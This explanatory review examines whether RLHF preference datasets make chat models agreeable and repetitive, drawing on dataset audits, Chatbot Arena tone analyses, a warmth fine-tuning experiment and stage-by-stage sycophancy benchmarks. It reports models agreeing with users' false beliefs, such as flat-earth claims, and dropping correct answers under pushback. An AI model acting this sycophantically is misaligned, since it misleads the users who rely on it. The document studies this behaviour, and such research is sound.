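# Do preference datasets used in RLHF push models toward agreeable, repetitive answers?

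## How preference data are made and used, and what "agreeable" and "repetitive" mean

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers, in which a rater has marked the best answer or scored each one. AI developers use such datasets to turn a language model, which on its own only continues text, into a chat assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train the model to give answers that raters will probably prefer, judging by past choices. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude.

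Chat models also have a reputation for agreeing with people too easily and for repeating themselves. Researchers disagree about whether preference datasets are the cause. Some of that disagreement is over definitions, since "agreeable" and "repetitive" each cover several behaviours that need not occur together.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user writes, "I'm nervous about leaving a steady job to open a bakery. Here's my budget. I think it adds up." The budget leaves out rent. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out the missing rent. A rater compares them and picks one, which becomes the chosen answer. The other becomes the rejected answer.

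By the time this choice has any effect, the model has already been through most of its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which might continue the bakery message with three more paragraphs of the same forum post. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers to a curated set of prompts, so it replies to the message instead of continuing it. Preference training follows, and some developers add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

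The model that enters preference training is called the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are answers. The starting policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x).

In classic RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r(x, y). Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, build theirs in the standard way. They take a fine-tuned language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

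P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If 55 of 100 raters pick A, its score must be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than B's to reproduce that split. A difference of 1 gives a 73 to 27 split. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset.

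That expression doesn't include the rater's reasons. One rater may have picked A for its kindness, another for its length, and a third because it was on the left, but all three choices push the scores in the same direction. Any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers can therefore raise an answer's reward, whether or not raters cared about it.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in one update. Chasing the score without restraint would lead the model toward text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The objective is to maximise

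average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

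Some numbers help here. Say the starting policy chooses between only two answers, giving A a probability of 10% and B 90%, and A scores 0.20 higher. With β = 1, the odds for A rise by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, and its probability goes from 10% to 12%. With β = 0.1 the factor is e^2, about 7.4, and A ends up at 45%. A smaller β thus means stronger optimisation, and 1/β is the optimisation pressure. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero under any β. Actual training only approximates the solution, but the formula gives the direction of travel. (The letters vary between papers. Dong and colleagues write η for β, while *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses β for the inverse, so that a larger value there means more pressure.)

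Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen one's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy itself:

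−log σ( β log[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)] )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model. Dong and colleagues note that DPO and the two-step method would produce the same policy if optimisation were perfect. In practice they can differ, because ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas PPO learns from answers the model has just produced during training.

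### The datasets

Six datasets, or families of datasets, keep coming up in this research, and a "chosen answer" means something a little different in each.

To build HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at every turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the helpfulness part, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the adversarial part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so their pick counts against that answer. Workers mostly applied their own idea of "helpful". The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

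Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt and compare the answers of two unnamed models. Visitors vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and learn the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). They get no rubric, because Chiang, Zheng and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one standard (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site exists to rank models, but its votes have the form of preference data, and Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models on them (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024). The site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

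In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought out disagreement. They asked participants to hold some conversations with language models about their values, some about a controversial subject and some about anything they liked. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. They instructed the models to use 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings.

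UltraFeedback is the only one of the six that relies on AI feedback, which is labels or scores from a language model instead of a person. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four answers to each prompt and had GPT-4 score them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Researchers then use the scores to label answers as chosen or rejected.

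HelpSteer is a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators rated each answer on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) switched to comparing answers directly on a scale from −3 to +3. The annotators worked under far more supervision than Arena's visitors. They followed written guidelines, and for the second and third releases, at least three people judged each item and the researchers discarded items on which the raters strongly disagreed.

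In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, annotators choose among four answers at a time. To make the answers differ, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, prompted a model to write several at once that represent diverse values. Some prompts came from the researchers and the rest from the annotators, who, according to *PLURAL* (2026), were instructed to talk about something that mattered to them or reflected their values. Each choice gives three chosen-rejected pairs, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gets 9,432 pairs from 3,144 English-language choices.

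| Dataset | Size | Raters | Origin of the answers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 160,000 comparisons | crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | Bai and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | about 240,000 votes by January 2024 | about 90,000 site visitors | more than 50 models | Chiang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 68,371 rated answers | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 21 models | Kirk and colleagues |
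| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | 17 models | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 rated answers | about 200 people in the US | one NVIDIA model | *HelpSteer* |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | about 1,000 people in the US | mostly NVIDIA models, some human writers | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions | 17 models | Wang and colleagues |
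| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in five countries | answers varied on purpose, plus a default Llama answer on the first turn | Zhang and colleagues |

### What "agreeable" can mean

Go back to the nervous baker and the budget without rent. Here are three possible replies.

Positive tone means cheerful or favourable wording, whatever the answer says. An example is the reply "Happy to help! Great news, this is an easy one to fix: you've left out the rent, so it doesn't add up yet." This reply corrects the user and doesn't address their nerves.

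Validation means affirming the user's feelings, claims or choices, whether or not they deserve it. For example, a model might tell a user who is nervous about quitting a job, "Anyone would be nervous about giving up a steady job. The budget has no rent in it, though, and it doesn't add up." Here the model affirms a reasonable feeling in sober language and still points out the mistake in the budget.

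Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. The reply "It adds up" is sycophantic when the user is wrong, even though it contains no warm words.

Sycophancy overlaps with validation, because a sycophantic reply nearly always validates something, if only the false claim itself. It is better thought of as validation in the wrong place. Validation in the right place is harmless and often kind, so *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores the two on separate axes. Its example is a user who believes the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated him for it. A good answer firmly corrects the belief while being gentle about the humiliation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between how a model engages with someone's view and whether it gives up its own judgment.

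Not every benchmark separates them. ELEPHANT, a widely used test of "social sycophancy", counts emotional validation toward the sycophancy score, so the sober second reply could score worse on it. A high ELEPHANT score is a different result from a high rate of endorsing false claims, even when both are called sycophancy.

### What "repetitive" can mean

Prompt echo is closeness in meaning between an answer and its prompt or the preceding turn. For example, a model might open its reply to the baker with "You're nervous about leaving your steady job to open a bakery, and you'd like to know whether your budget adds up." The same model might still word the rest of its replies differently each time.

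If someone asks a model to name the bakery in ten new conversations and nine of the replies are "Juniper's", the replies show sameness across samples, meaning that different answers to the same prompt are similar. Researchers call the extreme form mode collapse. The name doesn't echo anything in the request, and someone who saw only one reply wouldn't find it repetitive.

Stock phrasing is the reuse of a construction, and it shows up only across unrelated prompts. For example, a model tells the baker "It's not just a bakery, it's a gathering place" and tells someone else "It's not just a dishwasher, it's peace of mind." Neither line repeats its prompt, and the model may give the baker a very different answer on a second attempt.

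A rater can notice prompt echo in a single answer, and may recognise a stock phrase after reading enough answers. Sameness across samples is a property of the whole distribution π(y|x), so a rater comparing two answers cannot directly record a preference for or against it.

### How audits measure these things

People who audit preference datasets can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they score the answers and compare the average for chosen answers with the average for rejected ones. Two scoring methods are common.

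VADER measures sentiment with a word list and a few rules. Each word on the list has a rating from very negative to very positive. The rules adjust for negation ("not good"), intensifiers ("very good"), capital letters and exclamation marks, and VADER then scales the total to between −1 and +1. The score measures only how positive the tone is. The cheerful correction above scores high, while the sycophantic "It adds up" scores as neutral because it contains no emotionally charged word. Friendly words also accumulate in long answers and push their scores toward +1, so a difference in score between chosen and rejected answers may partly reflect a difference in length. This is less of a concern in PRISM, which has a 50-word limit, than in UltraFeedback, whose answers average about 300 tokens.

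The other measure is cosine similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are largely unrelated.

The figure measures different things depending on which texts are compared. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) compares each message in a dialogue with the two before it, and Shen and colleagues compare chosen answers with rejected ones. An audit of prompt echo compares answers with prompts, but relevance and echo look much the same in that comparison, since a useful reply about a bakery budget has to be about a bakery budget. The measure also detects agreement poorly. "The budget adds up" and "The budget doesn't add up" share a subject and most of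 their words, so their vectors lie close together. The measure mostly misses stock phrasing too, because the bakery line and the dishwasher line are about different things.

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measurement on PRISM and UltraFeedback. They acknowledge that such metrics cannot fully capture the subtler aspects of social behaviour.

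### Three explanations

Agreeable and repetitive answers could come from any of three parts of the formula for the trained policy: the reward r, the starting policy π₀, or the optimisation that combines them. Bian and colleagues attribute them to r, arguing that raters favour positive answers that stay close to the prompt and that models trained on those choices learn both habits. Yang and colleagues attribute sycophancy to π₀, arguing that pretraining and SFT largely form the habit before the model is trained on raters' choices. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, attributes loss of diversity to the optimisation itself, arguing that it concentrates probability on a narrow set of high-scoring answers whatever the raters prefer.

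## The view that preference data teach models a positive and repetitive style

The argument against preference data has three steps. Raters tend to pick answers that sound positive and stay close to the question. The reward model learns to score those features highly. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, and can exaggerate those features beyond what any rater intended.

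Raters don't have to enjoy flattery for this to happen. Suppose two replies to the nervous baker both point out the missing rent, and one of them opens with "What a lovely idea!" If 52 raters in 100 pick the friendlier reply, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score 0.08 higher. Hardly anyone would notice a preference that weak, but with β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the friendlier reply by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A model can also add a friendly opening to almost any answer, whereas it has to check each budget to find a missing cost. So a weak preference that applies to almost every answer might affect a model's style more than a strong preference that applies only occasionally.

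Bian and colleagues compare the result to social desirability bias, survey respondents' tendency to present themselves favourably. They argue that models learn how people like to be treated and end up optimised for "likability and comfort". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) extends this argument to sycophancy, suggesting that assuming the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful.

### Simulated group chats

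The most direct evidence for this view comes from 4,400 group chats that Bian and colleagues simulated with language models. In each chat, a single model played all the participants. The researchers gave every participant a topic and a role, such as a 34-year-old marketing coordinator in a mid-sized city. The participants took turns in a fixed order, writing two or three sentences at a time. The researchers prompted them to stay silent if they would only repeat something.

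There were 4,000 chats, one for each combination of eight models, 50 topics, two sources of roles and five group sizes. Another 400, all with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, had between 12 and 32 participants. The human conversations used for comparison came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of chats between pairs of crowdworkers.

Every model had higher VADER scores, which measure how positive the wording is, than both human datasets, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly from the people in TopicalChat (p = 0.971). In the models' chats, both consecutive messages and successive messages from the same participant were also closer in meaning than in the human chats.

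The chats tended to stay on their early topics. In one, the first message mentioned a park, and the participants kept talking about picnics and relaxing there without anyone suggesting another place. Bian and colleagues describe the chats as polite but emotionally flat because the models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. The models also used fewer emotional words overall.

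In the Llama 3.1 chats, tone became more positive as groups grew past five. Messages from different participants became less alike as groups grew from two to four, then more alike as they grew further.

Two of the eight models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They had lower sentiment scores than the other six and stayed less close to the opening topic. Bian and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning interrupts the tendency to produce pleasant text. But DeepSeek-Chat, which isn't a reasoning model, also had below-average similarity between messages, so something else in DeepSeek's training may have contributed too.

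The chats are good evidence that these models talk among themselves more pleasantly than crowdworkers do, but much weaker evidence of why. None of the eight models was a base model, so the chats can't show how positive the same models would have been without preference training. The closest to a base model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the researchers describe as having only limited alignment to human values, and it was also more positive than the crowdworkers.

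The comparison with humans is also loose, because the topics differed. The crowdworkers were getting acquainted or discussing something they had read, while 30 of the models' 50 topics were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. Debates produced the most similar messages of any kind of topic, so the choice of topics may explain some of the extra similarity.

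### The audit of PRISM and UltraFeedback

Bian and colleagues looked for the source of these habits in two preference datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback. Each answer in these datasets has a score, and the researchers treated answers above the midpoint of each scale as preferred and those below it as dispreferred. In both datasets, the preferred answers had more positive VADER scores and were closer in meaning to their prompts (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Both differences were larger in PRISM.

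The researchers don't report numerical effect sizes, and with this much data a low p-value doesn't imply a large gap. PRISM has 68,371 rated answers. If the answers' VADER sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of about 0.014 on the scale from −1 to +1 would be enough for p = 0.001. In UltraFeedback, a gap of 0.008 would be enough.

Bian and colleagues list 136,742 answers for PRISM and 511,728 for UltraFeedback, exactly twice the numbers that Kirk and colleagues (68,371) and Cui and colleagues (255,864) report for those datasets. The totals may count each answer once for sentiment and once for similarity, which would be harmless. But if each answer went into the same test twice, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √2.

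The midpoint split is a more serious problem. It put about 71% of the PRISM answers and 76% of the UltraFeedback answers on the preferred side. When all four answers to a prompt scored above the midpoint, the prompt had no dispreferred answers to compare them with. The audit therefore largely compares preferred answers to some prompts with dispreferred answers to others.

A made-up dataset shows how this can go wrong. It has 100 answers to cheerful prompts, such as requests for birthday ideas, and 100 answers to grim ones, such as questions about a war. The cheerful answers all have a sentiment score of 0.8, and the grim ones all have 0.1. Raters don't care about tone, but models happen to be better at answering cheerful prompts, so 90 of the cheerful answers get ratings above the midpoint, compared with 50 of the grim ones.

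| | Answers above the midpoint | Answers below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful prompts (sentiment 0.8) | 90 | 10 |
| Grim prompts (sentiment 0.1) | 50 | 50 |
| Average sentiment | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The high-scoring answers average (90 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1) / 140 = 0.55, and the low-scoring answers average (10 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1) / 60 = 0.22. The gap of 0.33 comes entirely from the prompts, even though it looks like a strong preference for positivity.

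A reward model trained on comparisons from this dataset would learn nothing about tone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so anything the answers share cancels out. Two birthday answers are equally cheerful, so cheerfulness can't explain why a rater chose one over the other.

This kind of error could arise in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues found that its conversations on controversial subjects included abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those without a set theme included recipes and travel. Answers about recipes tend to sound happier regardless of how much people like them. Participants could also use the rating slider differently, so that one person's 45 meant the same as another's 60. After the first turn, the software kept each participant with the model they had rated highest, so one successful conversation could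 produce a run of high scores on a single subject.

Refusals and length could distort even comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers received higher PRISM scores and refusals received lower ones. Phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered scores, though by less than refusals did. A reply such as "Sorry I cannot engage" contains no cheerful words and doesn't mention the subject of the prompt, so it would tend to score low on both of the audit's measures, but a rater who dislikes it probably just wanted an answer. The features that Kirk and colleagues tested, including formatting, explain only 6% of the variation in scores, but the sentiment gap could be small enough for those features to account for it.

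An answer's similarity to the prompt is even harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as President of South Africa and advises checking the latest sources. The participant preferred the second answer, which is correct and also repeats more of the question. An audit of similarity would probably count this pair as evidence that people prefer answers that echo the prompt. A better test would compare two correct, relevant answers of equal length, only one of which restates the question.

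Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed mechanisms are "correlational rather than causal". Only the PRISM data support their conclusion that human annotators prefer affirming answers, because GPT-4 produced the scores in UltraFeedback.

### Comparisons within the same prompt

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) looked for simple rules that could label preference data automatically. They tested sentiment as one candidate by running VADER on chosen and rejected answers to the same prompts.

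They used HH-RLHF, two versions of UltraFeedback, and MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 comparisons by human judges, most of them graduate students. UltraFeedback has two versions because researchers at the data company Argilla found inconsistencies in GPT-4's overall scores and built new pairs from the average of its separate ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities.

On average, chosen answers were more positive than rejected ones in all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Hauptvogel and colleagues then tested how often a rule that picks the more positive answer matched the rater's choice, and how often a rule that picks the longer answer did. The percentages exclude pairs for which a rule gave no pick.

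| Dataset | Raters | More positive answer was the chosen one | Longer answer was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| MT-Bench | mostly graduate students | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | GPT-4 | 55.9% | 67.4% |

The sentiment rule scored 52.4% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on MT-Bench, where random guessing would score 50%. In Bradley-Terry terms, these results correspond to score differences of about 0.10 and 0.38. The raters' preference for positive answers is therefore modest, though in the direction that Bian and colleagues describe. Some of it is probably a preference for long answers, since Hauptvogel and colleagues did not adjust the sentiment figures for length.

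The HH-RLHF dataset also trains models to be harmless, so a gap in sentiment between its chosen and rejected answers could partly reflect nastiness in the rejected ones. In the portion that the researchers examined, rejected answers contained 221 offensive words, compared with 139 in chosen answers.

Only UltraFeedback with overall scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.84). The midpoint audit probably used the same scores, since Bian and colleagues give a scale that runs to 10 and the separate ratings stop at 5. Hauptvogel's team had only about 4,800 pairs and could have missed a very small gap. Even so, much of the UltraFeedback gap in the midpoint audit probably came from differences between prompts.

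They also found that chosen answers had lower lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This is weak evidence for the claim about repetition. The chosen answers were longer, and the ratio falls in almost any text as it gets longer because words like "the" recur. The ratio also measures repetition of words within one answer, not whether a model echoes the prompt or gives everyone the same reply.

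#### Tone in Chatbot Arena votes

The best attempt to separate tone from length is *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, from LMArena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena. It adds emoji and tone to the controls in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which found that controlling for length and formatting changed the site's ranking of models. The researchers had a Gemini model sort the chatbots' replies in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told it to judge the manner of the replies and disregard how happy or sad the subject was, which a word list like VADER's can't do.

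They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each feature predicts the winner after controlling for the model's general strength and the other features. A positive coefficient means the feature is associated with winning. They also ran the regression with emoji and tone as the only style features. Comparing the two versions shows how much of tone's apparent effect is due to length and formatting.

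| Tone | Coefficient with length and formatting controlled | Coefficient without those controls |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

With the controls, the coefficient for a very positive tone falls by about a third, and the one for a positive tone falls by nearly half. Both stay above zero, so voters do seem to like warmth somewhat, and not just because they like long answers. Length has a coefficient of 0.2381, more than five times the largest tone coefficient, though such comparisons depend on how the analysts scaled each feature. Emoji had a slightly negative effect, close to zero.

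The differences look much bigger before any such adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, and stronger models may also write more positive answers.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, these voters were rewarding a model for following their instructions.

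After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. Chen and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better in unmeasured ways. In a controlled experiment, people would vote on versions of the same answer rewritten in several tones.

#### Other traits that raters reward

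Tone may be only a minor part of what raters respond to. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked whether people had voted for that answer. They report a "strength" between −1 and 1, which is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the judge and the voter each chose one answer over the other.

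The five traits with the highest strength in Chatbot Arena data were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), use of examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Warmth and friendliness were not among them. If every pair differed in formatting, a strength of 0.17 would mean that voters chose the more structured answer 58 or 59 times in 100.

The traits associated with losing responses included conciseness (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), refusals (−0.05) and admissions of uncertainty (−0.05). In an audit that measures only sentiment, a dislike of evasive answers could easily look like a preference for positive ones. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, human raters tended to prefer more formal language (0.10 to 0.13), which doesn't suggest much demand for chattiness.

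The confidence result may be more worrying than the sentiment results, because a preference for confident answers would reward falsehoods stated without hedging. VADER could score such answers as neutral.

These preferences vary between datasets. In the Arena data, answers that ended with a follow-up question won slightly less often, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM answers ending in a question mark scored higher. The findings also depend on which answers the raters saw. If all the answers to a prompt are equally warm, the votes can't be used to tell whether raters prefer warmth.

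*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. It uses sparse autoencoders to break embeddings down into features people can interpret, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand to look for sentiment.

None of these within-prompt results directly tests whether raters like answers that echo the prompt. Several datasets support the claim about a positive style, though the effect looks small. The claim about a repetitive style has far less support, all of it about answers that echo the prompt. Raters might also prefer familiar wording, a tendency called typicality bias, but measuring how close answers are to the prompt would not detect it.

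### Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

A preference for positive tone doesn't by itself explain why a model would tell the baker that a bad budget adds up. But the two could be connected if training a model to sound warm also makes it more willing to agree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this experimentally in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

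The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The researchers then fine-tuned five chat models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. All five had already been through their developers' usual training.

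Ibrahim and colleagues used a measure based on GPT-2, an older language model, to check that the models had become warmer. The measure compares how probable a text is after an opening like "My friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer than the originals.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.4 points. This is considerable, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

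To test for sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap between warm and original models widened from about 7 points on plain questions to 11, so only around 4 points seem to come specifically from agreeing with the user. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. In the researchers' example, a user feels down and thinks the earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

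Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. The fine-tuning procedure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates.

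Length doesn't explain the difference either. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for this only lowered the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

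This is strong evidence that warmth, as the researchers trained it, can increase sycophancy, but it is less clear that a preference for positive tone would do the same. The warm style included empathy, informal language and validating phrases as well as friendliness, so the experiment doesn't separate tone from validation. A sympathetic reply to someone who is sad may not score as positive on VADER. The researchers also point out that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in ways other than warmth.

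Ibrahim and colleagues also used a different training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which every example was warm. Preference data contain a much weaker signal for warmth, mixed with rewards for accuracy and other good qualities, and a rater who checks facts could penalise the mistakes that the warm models made. The size of the effect in this experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly RLHF would have the same effect.

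The effect may also depend on how developers build the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether this is true of a related side effect, the greater tendency of warm models to produce harmful content under adversarial prompting. Their alternative training data pair disagreeable users with warm, calm replies. For accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide.

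Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why warmth and agreement go together. Raters may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict, in which case preference data would be the cause. Or the connection may come from human writing, where people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. In that case, a model could learn the association in pretraining, and anything that later made it warmer, whether preference data or a simple instruction, would tend to make it more agreeable too.

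## The view that sycophancy is in place before preference training begins

If pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are the main source of sycophancy, a model should already be sycophantic when preference training starts. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers offer only finished models. A few developers of smaller models publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training, along with most of their training data.

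Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints of three such models: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. ("3B" means three billion parameters.) Tülu 3's developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, whose pretraining data are not public, but they released the data for the later stages. The preference training method was DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a close variant called APO for SmolLM3.

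The researchers conclude that preference training plays only a secondary, inconsistent part in sycophancy. They add that, if this is right, developers' choices of training data are more responsible for it than users' tastes, and fixing the preference stage alone won't be enough.

### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks, which ask quite different things of a model.

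SycEval uses 500 maths questions and 500 medical questions to test whether a model abandons a correct answer. When the model gets one right, GPT-5.5 writes a wrong answer and argues for it in four ways: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an explanation and a made-up citation. Each argument appears once as a reply to the model's answer and once in a new conversation, before the question. The score is the share of these attempts that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

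The opinion test comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). A user gives a short biography, states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks which of two positions the model takes. A score of 50% means the model sides with users as often as against them.

The prompts in ELEPHANT are requests for personal advice. Yang and colleagues average four of the benchmark's ratings, which cover how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the assumptions behind a question.

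| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final | Change in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
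| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others.

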